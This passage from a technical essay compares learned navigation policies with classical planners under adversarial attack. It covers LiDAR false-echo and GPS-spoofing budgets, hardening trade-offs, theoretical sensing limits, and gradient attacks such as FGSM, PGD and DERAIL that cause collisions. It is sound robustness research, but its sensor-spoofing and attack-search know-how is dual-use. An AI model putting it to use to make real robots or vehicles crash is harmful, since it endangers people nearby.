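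"Equal effort" is hard to define because training a policy takes far more computation than trying a planner setting. Each training run in that study took about 8 hours on 100 processor cores, or 800 core-hours. Trying one new planner setting on 100 tuning scenes of 30 seconds each takes less than one core-hour, if one core can simulate the robot in real time. Equal computation would therefore allow the planner about a thousand attempts for each training run, so neither equal computation nor an equal number of attempts is obviously fair. It makes more sense to tune each side until further attempts stop improving its score on the tuning scenes, then report the number of attempts, the computing time and the improvement over the default. Someone experienced with each method should tune it, because a specialist in neural networks may not know which planner settings matter.

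### Ordinary and hardened versions of both

Either kind of system can have defences against attack. To harden a policy, engineers usually use adversarial training, which means training it on readings that an attacker has altered, or smoothing, which makes its output change less when its input changes slightly. With π for the policy and θ for its weights, adversarial training looks for:

the θ that minimizes the average over training readings o of [ max over d in B of loss(π(o + d), o) ]

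As before, d is the attacker's change and B is the set of permitted changes. The loss measures how bad the chosen command is in the true situation.

Robust optimization does something similar for a planner, but while the robot drives. The planner receives an altered reading r and doesn't know d, so the true reading could be r − d for any d in B. It chooses:

the command u that minimizes [ max over d in B of cost(u, r − d) ]

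If B lets the attacker change each distance by up to 0.1 m, the worst case is that every obstacle is 0.1 m nearer than it looks, so robust optimization amounts to a wider safety margin. If B lets the attacker hide obstacles completely, an obstacle could be anywhere, so the robust choice is never to move. The planner then needs another source of information, such as a camera or a floor plan, to cross-check the LiDAR.

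Wider margins make collisions harder to cause, but they also make the robot easier to freeze. In the illustrative example, doubling the margin from 0.1 m to 0.2 m means that an attacker must make an obstacle look more than 0.2 m too far away to cause a collision. But the planner now treats the robot as 0.8 m wide, so an attacker can freeze it by making a 0.9 m gap look just over 0.1 m narrower, compared with 0.3 m before. Filtering has a similar tradeoff. If the costmap software marks a cell only after three scans in a row agree, a single false echo has no effect, but a real obstacle appears on the map 0.4 seconds late. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers 0.2 m in that time.

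A fair comparison tests an ordinary and a hardened version of each system with and without the attack. The results below are invented, and the ordinary versions have the same scores as in the earlier test with false echoes.

| System (illustrative) | Scenes completed without attack | Scenes completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 180 | 120 |
| Hardened policy | 176 | 155 |
| Ordinary planner | 180 | 150 |
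| Hardened planner | 172 | 168 |

The planner leads the policy by 30 scenes under attack when neither system is hardened and by 13 when both are. Hardening adds 35 scenes for the policy and 18 for the planner. A tester who compared only the hardened policy with the unhardened planner would find the policy ahead by 5 scenes and might conclude that learned navigation is more robust.

That comparison tests whether a defence can bring a network up to the level of an undefended planner. A company that already runs such a planner and can't modify it may want to know this. But the result mixes the effect of learning with the effect of the defence, so it can't show which approach is more robust. Comparing a defended planner with an undefended network has the same flaw and would give the planner a lead of 48 scenes.

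The defences should also get equal tuning effort. Both sides should prepare for the same set B. The tester should design a new attack for each of the four systems, because a filter or a hardened network may stop an old attack but still fail against one designed for it.

### What hardening has cost learned policies

The clean column of that table matters because hardening can damage ordinary performance, and in 2021 the damage looked severe. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a wheeled robot that follows a person from about 1 m away. A network turned each LiDAR scan of 541 distances into one of seven commands, such as "stay" or "left forward". With ordinary training, the robot completed all seven test scenarios, including a narrow hallway and a route around boxes. But an altered scan could make the same network choose "forward"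 with a large object 10 cm in front of the robot.

The team then trained networks never to choose a forward command when the scan showed something within 20 cm ahead. They used interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values for each distance through the network, layer by layer, and calculates limits that the outputs cannot exceed. If the limits rule out "forward", the network cannot choose it for any scan in those ranges. The mildest version of the rule applied when three neighbouring beams measured under 20 cm. The next version needed only a single beam under 20 cm, and the strictest also covered a wider range of values for the other beams.

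| Training | Scenarios completed | Correct commands on validation scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7 of 7 | 84.7% |
| Mildest rule | 5 of 7 | 76.8% |
| Single-beam rule | 4 of 7 | 73.4% |
| Strictest rule | 0 of 7 | 53.2% |

The decline is steady enough to take seriously, even though there were only seven scenarios. Part of it comes from the training method rather than the rule, since the network with the strictest rule got only 57.3% of its training scans right. A line of ordinary code that blocks forward commands whenever a front beam reads under 20 cm would give the same guarantee without retraining. The guarantee holds only when the altered scan still shows the object, so an attacker can get around it by making the object disappear from the scan.

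A year later, Lechner, Amini and colleagues tested whether newer methods had solved the problem (*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, 2022). They trained 456 models, using larger networks, smoother activation functions and improved forms of adversarial training. On the LiDAR task, the best network with a safety guarantee averaged 78.7% correct commands, compared with about 85% for the best ordinary ones. The earlier robot experiments had suggested that acceptable driving needs more than 80%. In a closed-loop driving simulator, most networks with ordinary training drove all 200 runs in familiar seasons without leaving the road. No network trained against the larger attacks could drive safely.

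Their third task, recognizing hand gestures in camera images, went better. The most accurate ordinary network got 94.1% of new images right but only 0.8% of validation images under attack. After the improved adversarial training, their largest vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, got 88.9% of new images right and 89.7% of validation images under attack. Lechner and colleagues still concluded that the loss of accuracy outweighed the gain in robustness across their experiments, but the loss varied by task and network.

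Newer evidence suggests that the downside can be very small. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) trained one network to steer four simulated robots across an 8 × 8 grid. Each robot sees a 5 × 5 window around itself, with separate layers for obstacles, other robots and the direction of its goal. Every cell in a layer holds 0 or 1, and the attacker may shift each value by a limited amount at every step. The scores are the share of robots that reach their goals, and the last column shows the lowest score across 21 attack settings.

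| Training | Without attack | Under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 2.5% |
| Adversarial training | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Adversarial training, then smoothing during further training | 95.0% | 77.5% |
| Adversarial training, then smoothing taught afterwards from recorded runs | 57.5% | 0.8% |

The smoothing is based on a method that adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common action. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common action comes up with probability p, that action cannot change for any alteration smaller than

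R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.13. Running a network this way lowered clean success to about 65%, so Ahmed instead rewarded a large R in training and ran the finished network without noise. The guarantee then no longer applies. It would have been of little use anyway, because R limits the square root of the summed squares of all 75 changes. Shifting every value by 0.2 gives a total of 1.73, while the average R of the best policy was 0.14.

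The study is a good model for comparing ordinary and hardened policies. All versions share one network design, the scenes for training, selection and testing are separate, and Ahmed chose which stage of adversarial training to keep by its performance under attack. The hardened policies received more training, because they started from the finished ordinary policy. The extra training probably explains little of the gain, since the ordinary policy had already levelled off near 96%.

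The attacks are a bigger concern. The ordinary policy scored 2.5% under a one-step attack with a limit of 0.2, but 72.5% under a ten-step attack with the same limit, even with five random restarts. Ten steps should do at least as much damage as one, so the longer attack was probably poorly set up, and the hardened policies may be weaker than they appear. The study also includes no classical planner, so it covers only the policy half of the two-by-two comparison. Its one task, on an 8 × 8 grid, is much simpler than navigating a robot with a LiDAR.

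### Matching speed and caution

A slow robot has more time to recover from a false reading. If the robot in the illustrative example needs 0.25 m to stop from 0.5 m/s, it needs only about 0.06 m from half that speed. If an attacker hides an obstacle until the robot is 0.2 m away, the robot can stop in time only at the lower speed. Driving slowly can also help the attacker, because each crossing includes more scans that the attacker may be able to alter. A 10 m crossing takes 100 scans at 0.5 m/s and 200 at 0.25 m/s.

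Learned policies and planners often differ in speed. In the physical tests by Xu, Xiao and colleagues, the network needed less than half the planner's time on the easiest course. In the study by Li and colleagues, the planners were faster. They regularly reached the 4 m/s limit set for every drone, while NavRL never flew faster than 1 m/s. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a drone flying at 4 m/s needs sixteen times as much room to stop as the same drone at 1 m/s. Flying slowly did not lower NavRL's scores, because the scenes were at most 60 m long and each flight was allowed 90 seconds.

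Li and colleagues report that NavRL did almost as well on sluggish drones as on nimble ones, while the planners got much worse. They suggest that the policy can't exploit a nimble drone or that its training included few fast manoeuvres. NavRL's low speed may be enough to explain the result, because a drone flying at 1 m/s rarely needs to manoeuvre hard. Testing a planner limited to 1 m/s would have shown whether it is.

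Systems given the same speed limit can still fly at different speeds, which makes their success counts hard to compare. Yu and colleagues set an expected maximum of 3 m/s for every system whose speed they could adjust, but Agile averaged 3.0 m/s and Fast-Planner 2.1 m/s. LPA, whose speed was not adjustable, completed 35 of 50 flights at 8.6 m/s, while Fast-Planner completed 39 at about a quarter of that speed. LPA's result is arguably more impressive, but success counts alone would rank it lower.

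The tester can instead adjust the limits until both systems take the same average time on clean scenes, then run the attack without changing anything. The average should cover only scenes that both systems complete, because otherwise a system that fails the long, difficult scenes will seem fast. If a network has a fixed speed, adjusting the planner is usually easier. Scaling down the network's speed and turning rate together keeps the robot on the same arc, but the network may never have trained at the lower speed.

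If the systems can't fly at the same speed, or nobody knows which speed the buyer will choose, the tester can run each system at several speeds and report success against travel time. Yu and colleagues did this on a forest course, without attacks. The planners had trouble at high speed because the drone often overshot an obstacle before a new path was ready. On the drone's own computer, each update took LPA 12 milliseconds and Fast-Planner 39 milliseconds, in which time a drone flying at 9 m/s covers about 35 cm.

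Such a curve can change the reading of the illustrative results. Suppose that, when the ordinary policy completed 120 scenes under attack and the ordinary planner 150, the policy was taking 20 seconds per clean crossing and the planner 30. Testing both at three speeds might give these invented figures:

| Average clean crossing time (illustrative) | Policy, scenes completed under attack | Planner, scenes completed under attack |
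|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 120 | 110 |
| 30 seconds | 144 | 150 |
| 40 seconds | 147 | 161 |

The planner's lead of 30 scenes shrinks to 6 when both take 30 seconds to cross, so most of the original lead came from the difference in speed. At 20 seconds the policy is ahead. On these figures, the policy is the better choice for a warehouse that needs crossings in 20 seconds, and the planner is better for one that can wait 40 seconds.

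## Setting an attack budget that means the same for both

A count of scenes completed under attack means little unless the tester states what the attacker was allowed to do. The set B of permitted changes could contain only scans with one false echo, or it could contain any scan, and the network and the planner may rank differently in the two cases. An attack budget specifies B, what the attacker may know, and how much computing the attack may use.

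### The dimensions of a budget

Let d_i be the attacker's change to the distance that beam i reports. The usual limit in machine learning caps every change at the same size ε:

B = { d : |d_i| ≤ ε for every beam i }

Another kind of limit caps the number of readings that may change:

B = { d : d_i ≠ 0 for at most k beams }

These limits allow very different attacks. If ε is 0.2 m, the attacker can shift all 360 distances slightly but can't put a false obstacle in the middle of an empty gap. If k is 1, the attacker can change only one distance, but by several metres, which is enough to close a gap on the planner's costmap.

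Real LiDAR attackers are closer to the second description. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) measured how many false points its equipment could reliably produce, took 60 as the maximum, and modelled attackers with 20, 40 or 60 points whose distance they could adjust. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of LiDAR attacks, many vehicles' LiDARs keep only the strongest echo on each beam, so a false point has to replace the true one. Counts of false points are comparable only on the same LiDAR model at the same rotation speed, according to *PhantomLiDAR* (2024).

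The number of false points also depends on the attacker's distance. Fukunaga and Sugawara (2024), in *Random Spoofing Attack against LiDAR-Based Scan Matching SLAM*, counted them outdoors at distances of up to 40 m and fitted the formula

P(r) = 66.7 · e^(−0.063r)

where r is the distance in metres. This gives about 49 points at 5 m, 36 at 10 m and 5 at 40 m. When they added the formula to their driving simulation, the attack distorted the car's map less than it had without any loss over distance, although it still worked.

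The angular sector limits where the altered beams can be. *Navigating Threats* puts it at about 10° for the attacks it covers. *D-SLAMSpoof* uses 80° and cites research in which attackers replaced nearly all the points in a sector that wide. In the illustrative example, a 10° sector covers almost all of a 0.9 m gap seen from 5 m away. From 1 m away, the gap spans 48°, so the same sector covers about a fifth of it.

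The budget should limit the attack's duration in seconds, because ten altered scans last 2 seconds for a system that reads five scans a second but 10 seconds for one that reads one. It should also specify who chooses when the attack happens, because altering 25 scans in a row at the narrowest gap will usually do more harm than altering 25 spread over the crossing.

The test has to continue after the attack ends. Fukunaga and Sugawara injected false points while the simulated car drove 5 m. The car's estimate of its position began to drift only after the injection stopped, and was off by 5 m about 125 m later. The car had no GPS or motion sensor to correct the error, and the simulation covered a single urban scene, so the drift may be a different size in other vehicles.

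Equal knowledge means the same kind of access to both systems. If the attacker has the network's weights, the attacker should also have the planner's source code, safety margin and scoring weights. Access during the run is separate, because an attacker may know how the planner works without being able to see its current costmap.

A query is one test of how a system responds. A network computes a command in a single evaluation, while the dynamic-window planner may simulate 800 arcs to choose one, so equal numbers of queries can require very different computing times. It also matters when the computing happens. *Occluding the Solution Space* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of placing boxes to block a robot arm. A method that repeatedly queried a planner took about 1,225 seconds for each new task. The paper's own method took 1,251 seconds to prepare for a given arm, but then only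 1.3 seconds per task. The two methods take about the same time for one task, but for a hundred tasks the first would need 34 hours and the second 23 minutes.

Detectability limits how suspicious the altered readings may look. Fukunaga and Sugawara placed their false points behind the car because they assumed that a detector was checking the area in front. If a detector checks the sensor no matter which planner is driving, the shared budget should include its limit. A filter that only one system uses is part of that system's defence, and the attacker should have to evade it only when attacking that system.

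A complete budget for false echoes in the illustrative example might look like this:

| Dimension | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|
| Change per reading | Any shorter distance, but no closer than 1 m to the LiDAR |
| Number of readings | 10 of 360 beams in each scan |
| Angular sector | 10°, in a direction the attacker chooses |
| Duration and timing | 5 seconds without a break, starting when the attacker chooses |
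| Knowledge | Code, settings and weights of both systems, but not their internal state during the run |
| Queries and computing | 1,000 simulated crossings and 10 hours of computing per system |
| Detectability | Must pass the checks in the LiDAR's own software |

### Why equal numbers are not equal budgets

Papers on learned policies often limit how much an attack can change the network's input after scaling. Suppose the network in the example receives distances divided by 10 m, so that every input lies between 0 and 1. A limit of 0.02 then allows a change of 0.2 m. If the same network used a LiDAR with a 30 m range and divided distances by 30 m, the same limit would allow a change of 0.6 m.

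A limit of 0.02 has a different effect on other inputs. It is about five levels in a camera image with 256 brightness levels, which a person would hardly notice. It is also about five units on a costmap with values from 0 to 254. With the scoring weights that Zheng used, five units of obstacle cost count as much as ending an arc 5 mm farther from the goal. Applying the 0.02 limit to both the network's scan and the planner's costmap would therefore let an attack move walls by 0.2 m in the scan but have almost no effect on the planner.

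Some limits have no physical meaning. Ahmed's attacks, for example, shifted grid values of 0 or 1 by up to 0.2. A sensor that reports cells only as empty or occupied would never produce 0.2, so the limit can't be converted into metres.

The attack budget is best defined as a limit on changes to the sensor's readings, before either system processes them. The attacker adds a change d, chosen from an allowed set B, to the scan o. The network then receives f(o + d), where f divides by 10 m, and the planner receives g(o + d), where g builds a costmap. The same 0.2 m reduction in a measured distance changes the network's input by 0.02 and may move an obstacle by four cells on a costmap with 5 cm cells. The attacker may choose a different d for each system, provided both come from the same B.

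This doesn't solve the problem when the two systems use different sensors, because brightness levels can't be converted into metres. The tester can instead describe the attacker, for example by distance from the robot and time within range, and measure what such an attacker could do to each sensor. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 71 papers on attacks against robotic vehicles, describes attacks in these terms. It records an attack's cost, whether it works from more than 5 m away and whether the attacker has to transmit a signal. Costs and distances are at least in the same units for a camera and a LiDAR.

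### Which changes are physically plausible

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, another survey with the same short title, analysed 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones. They describe each error by its precision, its continuity from one frame to the next, its intensity and its distance from the vehicle, and then trace the conditions under which it reaches the wheels or rotors. Their review suggests these limits for the main sensors:

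| Sensor | Changes attackers have shown | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | False points, missing objects, false position estimates | Viewing angle, distance, number of points, randomized pulse timing in newer models |
| Camera | Missed, false or misclassified objects, wrong depth | Lighting, distance, changing viewpoint |
| Radar | False, missing or displaced objects | Signal strength, precise control of the apparent angle |
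| GPS | Shifted position | Precision of only metres, cross-checks against other sensors |
| Motion sensors | False acceleration or rotation | Short range, alignment, shielding |

A false vehicle that a LiDAR attacker places in front of a car will cause hard braking only if it outweighs the camera's evidence, lasts for several frames and appears close to the car. Zhang and colleagues think an object less than 5 m away is difficult to fake against modern sensors and robust detectors, because real objects at that distance return dense points. They consider a moving false vehicle at medium range more feasible. The car's tracking software would follow it, and the prediction software would extend its path until it seemed about to collide with the car.

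That difficulty at short range applies less to the planner in the illustrative example, because its costmap marks a cell as occupied after a single echo, while an object detector needs enough points to recognize a car. A tester who borrows a minimum distance from object-detector research may therefore make the attack on the costmap too weak.

Simulated attacks are also more reliable than real ones. Zhang and colleagues rate an attack's continuity as medium at best if it succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames. An attack that succeeds on 90% of scans, independently each time, will falsify five in a row only 59% of the time. The budget can include a success rate below 100%, and doing so matters most for a system that filters its input over several scans.

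Other parts of the vehicle, such as additional sensors or ordinary software, can also stop an error. Only 4 of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or localization had been tested on systems that combine several sensors. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, may not predict the movement of a nearly stationary object, so an attack that relies on a false prediction for a parked car would fail there.

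An attack on one sensor can also affect another. Xu, Han and colleagues describe how interference with a motion sensor can trigger unnecessary camera stabilization, which blurs the image and leads to misclassified objects. Even if a budget covers only the motion sensor, it has to account for the effect on the camera.

Both surveys exclude networks that turn sensor readings directly into commands. The sensor limits they report still apply to such a network if it uses the same LiDAR, but their findings on how errors spread do not. The network has no separate detector or tracker to stop an error, but only testing can show whether that makes it more vulnerable. The surveys also don't list everything an attacker could do. Xu, Han and colleagues identified 103 ways that spoofing could affect a vehicle's actions, and earlier work had tried only 26 of them.

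### A budget set by a detector

A detector can supply a limit in physical units. Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, derived one for PX4, widely used autopilot software for drones. PX4 predicts the drone's position and compares it with the GPS reading. From the difference it calculates a test ratio, and if the ratio exceeds 1, it ignores the reading. A long series of rejected readings can reveal the attack. The set of permitted changes is then:

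B = { d_1, …, d_T : the test ratio stays at or below 1 at every step }

In a simulation, Jung and colleagues gradually shifted the GPS position and found that PX4's estimate moved with it by about 0.1 m every 0.1 seconds without exceeding the threshold. The paper gives the size of the shift as both 0.00003 and 0.0003 degrees every three seconds. The smaller figure fits the rest of the data, because the total error after 35 seconds was about 0.00035 degrees, which is 39 m, or 1.1 m per second. At the larger figure, an attacker could shift the position about ten times as fast.

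They then tested a learned policy that flies a simulated drone using a depth image and the distance and direction to its target. One attacker could replace the drone's position reading with any value, while the other could shift it by at most 0.1 m per step. The unconstrained attacker searched for a position that made the policy fly into an obstacle, which required knowing the policy and estimating what the drone's camera saw. The constrained attacker only needed to know where the drone was. The drone started 100 m from an obstacle, with its target 150 m away. Both attackers caused collisions, and the constrained one did so whether the target was directly behind the obstacle or 30 m to the side.

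The result shows that a limit that looks small at each step can still allow a collision, because the changes add up. The paper presents individual flights and no success rates, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Jung and colleagues couldn't connect the policy to PX4, so they measured the limit in one simulation and imposed it on the policy's input in another. The limit may also be too strict. They report that the attack could keep the test ratio below 0.2, so a rate faster than 0.1 m per step might also have passed the detector.

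Jung and colleagues did not test a classical planner, but the same budget would suit one because PX4 estimates the position before the policy or planner uses it. They argue that their policy is vulnerable because the depth image and the target's position enter the same network, so a false position can outweigh a visible obstacle. A dynamic-window planner would also head in the wrong direction, but it would still reject arcs that hit obstacles on its costmap. False positions could misplace older obstacles on that costmap, though, so the advantage is not certain.

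### Failures that no controller can avoid

Under a large enough budget, the altered readings no longer contain the information needed to drive safely. Suppose that in the illustrative example the LiDAR is at the front of the robot and level with the edges of a 0.9 m gap. One beam measures 0.45 m to the left edge and another 0.45 m to the right edge. To keep the arithmetic simple, the controller uses only these two distances. If the attacker can displace each edge by 0.2 m, the gap can look 0.5 m wide. The planner needs 0.6 m, so it freezes.

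If an attacker can move each edge of a gap by 0.15 m, a 0.3 m gap, which is too narrow for the robot, and the 0.9 m gap can both look 0.6 m wide and produce identical scans. A controller that drives on will hit the edges of the narrow gap, and one that stops will freeze at the wide gap. A controller that drives on with probability p is right with probability p at the wide gap and 1 − p at the narrow one, so it averages one correct decision out of two. No network or planner acting on that scan alone can handle both gaps correctly, so changing the planner's margin would not solve the problem.

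More generally, an attacker who can change each distance by up to ε can make two scenes look identical if no distance differs between them by more than 2ε. The narrowest gap that the 0.4 m robot could fit through has edges 0.2 m from the centre, compared with 0.45 m for the 0.9 m gap. The difference is 0.25 m, so the attacker can make the two gaps look the same once ε reaches 0.125 m. Below that, a controller that enters only gaps that look at least 0.65 m wide would still tell them apart. The planner's threshold is 0.6 m, so at an ε of 0.12 m it may try to enter a gap slightly narrower than the robot. That failure would be due to the planner's threshold, since a threshold of 0.65 m would prevent it.

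Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, derived a limit of this kind for any controller, whatever its design or computing power. For a single decision, let R be the best success rate possible with the sensor, and R₀ the best possible without it, by always taking the same action. One version of their result is:

R · log₂(R / R₀) + (1 − R) · log₂((1 − R) / (1 − R₀)) ≤ I

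where I is the information, in bits, that the reading gives about the true situation. If wide and narrow gaps are equally likely, R₀ is 0.5. When the attacker makes every scan look the same, I is 0 and R can't exceed 0.5. With half a bit of information, R can't exceed about 0.89. Majumdar and colleagues extended the limit to sequences of decisions and compared it with the performance of a neural network and a hand-written planner that avoided obstacles using a noisy depth sensor. They studied noise, not attacks, but an attacker who follows a fixed rule in effect replaces the sensor with a worse one, so the limit still applies.

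The R₀ term also points to a problem with the 200 illustrative scenes. Their gaps are all about 0.9 m wide, so a network could learn to drive through any opening without checking its width, and it would look robust under this attack. The tester should add scenes with 0.3 m gaps, where the robot has to find another way round.

A controller can escape the limit if it has information that the attacker can't alter. When the gap is 5 m ahead, the beams to its edges point almost straight forwards, so changing their measured distance by 0.2 m shifts the apparent edges sideways by less than 2 cm. A costmap that keeps scans from that distance could still show the true width later. A floor plan or a camera might also help. A whole-stack comparison should count such advantages, while a same-perception comparison should remove them.

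Some failures under attack result from lost information rather than a weakness in the controller. A tester can look for these failures by checking whether an altered scan could also have come from a scene that requires a different action. If both systems fail in such scenes, the result is better evidence about the sensor than about learning or planning.

### Reporting the whole curve

A single budget can give a misleading answer even when it is the same for both systems. These invented results come from running the illustrative test with several limits on the change to each distance:

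| Largest change per reading (illustrative) | Policy, scenes completed | Planner, scenes completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 180 | 180 |
| 0.05 m | 165 | 179 |
| 0.10 m | 145 | 176 |
| 0.15 m | 125 | 160 |
| 0.20 m | 105 | 60 |
| 0.30 m | 70 | 20 |

At 0.15 m the planner is ahead by 35 scenes, but at 0.20 m the policy is ahead by 45. The policy gets steadily worse as the attack gets stronger, while the planner performs well until the attack uses up its 0.3 m of spare width and then freezes at many gaps. Publishing either row alone would hide this reversal. A buyer who expects changes of up to 0.1 m should prefer the planner.

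The tester can also report the budget needed to cause failure. If S(b) is the success rate under budget b, the budget needed to reduce success to q is:

b(q) = the smallest b for which S(b) ≤ q

In the illustrative table, linear interpolation puts the attack limit that halves successes at about 0.24 m for the policy and 0.19 m for the planner. A low value means that the system fails under weak attacks. This value is easier to compare with what a real attacker can do than a success rate at an arbitrary limit, but it should be reported with the full success curve, because here it favours the policy even though the planner does better under every attack of 0.15 m or less.

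Tang and colleagues report their results in both forms. They simulated a seven-jointed arm reaching into cluttered table scenes and added boxes with 5 cm sides to block its way. The budget was the number of boxes. They tested three classical planners that search by random sampling, with 500 runs for each combination of planner, scene, attack and budget. For RRT, a planner that grows a tree of possible movements, these were the average numbers of boxes needed in the first scene:

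| How the attack placed the boxes | 80% success | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.2 | 15.7 | 25.6 | 35.3 | 50.8 |
| By repeatedly querying a planner | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 12.4 |
| In the space the arm is most likely to use | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

The planner and the scene are the same in every row, so the budget needed to cause failure also depends on how good the attack is. A tester who tried only random boxes would have overestimated the number the planner can withstand by a factor of about twelve. Even the last row gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might need fewer boxes.

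A large budget can also hide differences between systems. In the third scene, with three boxes placed by the strongest attack, RRT succeeded in 65.0% of runs and another planner, PRM\*, in 47.4%. With five boxes, all three planners failed every time, so testing only with five would have made them look equally fragile.

These boxes are real objects, so the study tests changes to the scene, not sensor attacks. When a planner finds no path, there may be none to find. The complete failure with five boxes could reflect a limit shared by all controllers, but the tests don't prove it, because each planner had only five seconds and one attempt. The estimates are also slightly noisy. In one reported case, cutting success to 0% took fewer boxes than cutting it to 20%, which is impossible if both figures are exact.

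Tang and colleagues tried the same method on two learned policies that control an arm from camera images and written instructions. With one well-placed box, OpenVLA succeeded in 34.0% of runs and π0.5 in 47.4%. With three boxes, the rates were 0% and 14.2%. The classical planners succeeded more often, in 22.4% to 65.0% of runs with three boxes, depending on the planner and the scene. But the study gives no success rates for the learned policies without added boxes. With one box placed at random, OpenVLA succeeded in 45.6% of runs, while the classical planners succeeded in at least 75%. Much of the difference may therefore have existed before the attack. Plotting success rates against the attack budget, starting at zero boxes, would have shown how much.

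## How learned policies and classical planners are attacked

An attack budget limits what an attacker may change, but the attacker still has to find a damaging change within it. In the illustrative example, an attacker who could only add or subtract 0.2 m at each of the 360 beams would have 2³⁶⁰ possible scans at every step, a number with 109 digits. That is too many to try, so the attacker needs a way to tell which changes bring the system closer to failure. For a network, the attacker can use the gradients of its output with respect to its input. A planner has few useful gradients, but the attacker can guide the search using the thresholds, cost functions and rules in its code.

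### Following a network's gradient

Let L(o) be whatever the attacker wants to increase when the network receives the reading o, such as the turning rate to the left or the gap between the network's command and the correct one. The gradient ∇L(o) lists how fast L rises as each number in the reading increases. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, moves every number by the full permitted amount ε in the direction that raises L:

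d = ε · sign(∇L(o))

Suppose each of the 360 distances affects the turning rate by 0.02 radians per second per metre, some to the left and some to the right. With ε at 0.2 m, FGSM chooses the sign of each change so that all the effects add up, and the turning rate changes by 360 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 1.44 radians per second. If the attacker picked the signs at random, most effects would cancel and the typical change would be about 0.08 radians per second. This helps explain why random noise barely affected the steering network that Dinashi tested, while attacks of the same size made it fail quickly.

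FGSM assumes that the slopes stay the same over the whole change, which is rarely true of a real network. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recalculates the slopes after each one:

d_{k+1} = Π_B [ d_k + α · sign(∇L(o + d_k)) ]

Here k counts the steps of the search on a single scan, α is the length of a step, and Π_B moves the result to the nearest change that the budget permits. If the budget caps the change to each reading at ε, Π_B clips each change to ±ε. FGSM is PGD with one step of length ε, starting from a change of zero. Because PGD can get stuck at a weak change, attackers often run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

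Both methods suit budgets that allow a small change to every reading. They work less well for false echoes, where the attacker changes ten beams by several metres, because the slope at the true distance is a poor guide to what happens 4 m away. An attacker could still run PGD on each of the 360 possible groups of ten neighbouring beams, starting from several false distances each time.

The attacker may also be unable to run a new search for every reading. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, tested attacks that need only one search in advance. They added up the gradients over a set of recorded images to find a single pattern, then added it to every image the robot received. No pixel could change by more than about 6% of its range. The robots were simulated arms, not vehicles, and all five policies were trained by behaviour cloning, in which a network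 learns to imitate recorded demonstrations. Each pair of figures below gives the success rate without and with the attack, and each figure comes from 150 runs.

| Policy | Lift a cube | Move a can | Fit a nut on a rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| Implicit BC | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Diffusion Policy | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
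| VQ-BeT | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

Kalra and colleagues describe implicit BC as the most robust of the five policies. Only the cube task supports this, because implicit BC hardly ever succeeded at the other two tasks even without an attack. Unlike the other policies, it rates many sampled actions and carries out the best-rated one. The attack raised the training loss without accounting for this sampling, so an attack that did account for it might have done more damage.

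The study also tested patterns on networks other than the ones they were made for. On the nut task, the pattern made for Diffusion Policy cut vanilla BC to 4% and VQ-BeT to 22%, compared with 64% and 68% under random noise. The pattern made for vanilla BC left Diffusion Policy at 93%. On the cube task, patterns made for one copy of Diffusion Policy left separately trained copies at 97%, whereas a pattern made with a copy's own weights cut it to 47%. Results from attacking one network may therefore be a poor guide to another, even one of the same design. All the networks in the study used the same type of image encoder. A planner that works from a LiDAR costmap has nothing like it, so there is no reason to expect such a pattern to transfer to the planner.

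### Choosing what to maximize

The attacker's choice of L matters as much as the search method. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four driving networks that each choose from a fixed list of up to 16,384 candidate paths. Each network scores every candidate based on the camera images and outputs the one with the highest score, and no later step checks that path for collisions.

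Picking the highest score is a sudden choice, so it has no useful slope. The attack, called DERAIL, replaces the chosen path with a weighted average of all the candidates during the search:

path = Σ_v softmax(β · score_v) · candidate_v

Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and a large β gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring candidate. The weighted average of the candidate paths changes smoothly with the scores, so PGD can optimize it. DERAIL searches for image changes that make this averaged path go farther forward or sideways, or brake more abruptly. The tests used the network's normal choice of path, not this average.

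Bouzidi and colleagues compared DERAIL with three other attacks under the same limit, which allowed changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 in the front camera image. Two raised the network's training loss, and the third pushed the network's internal features for the image as far as possible from their normal values. The table gives collision rates in NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recorded drives.

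| Network | No attack | Feature attack | Loss attack (standard PGD) | Loss attack (DP-Attacker) | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 21.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 16.0% | 29.8% | 17.9% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 11.2% | 30.7% | 30.8% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 7.5% | 25.8% |

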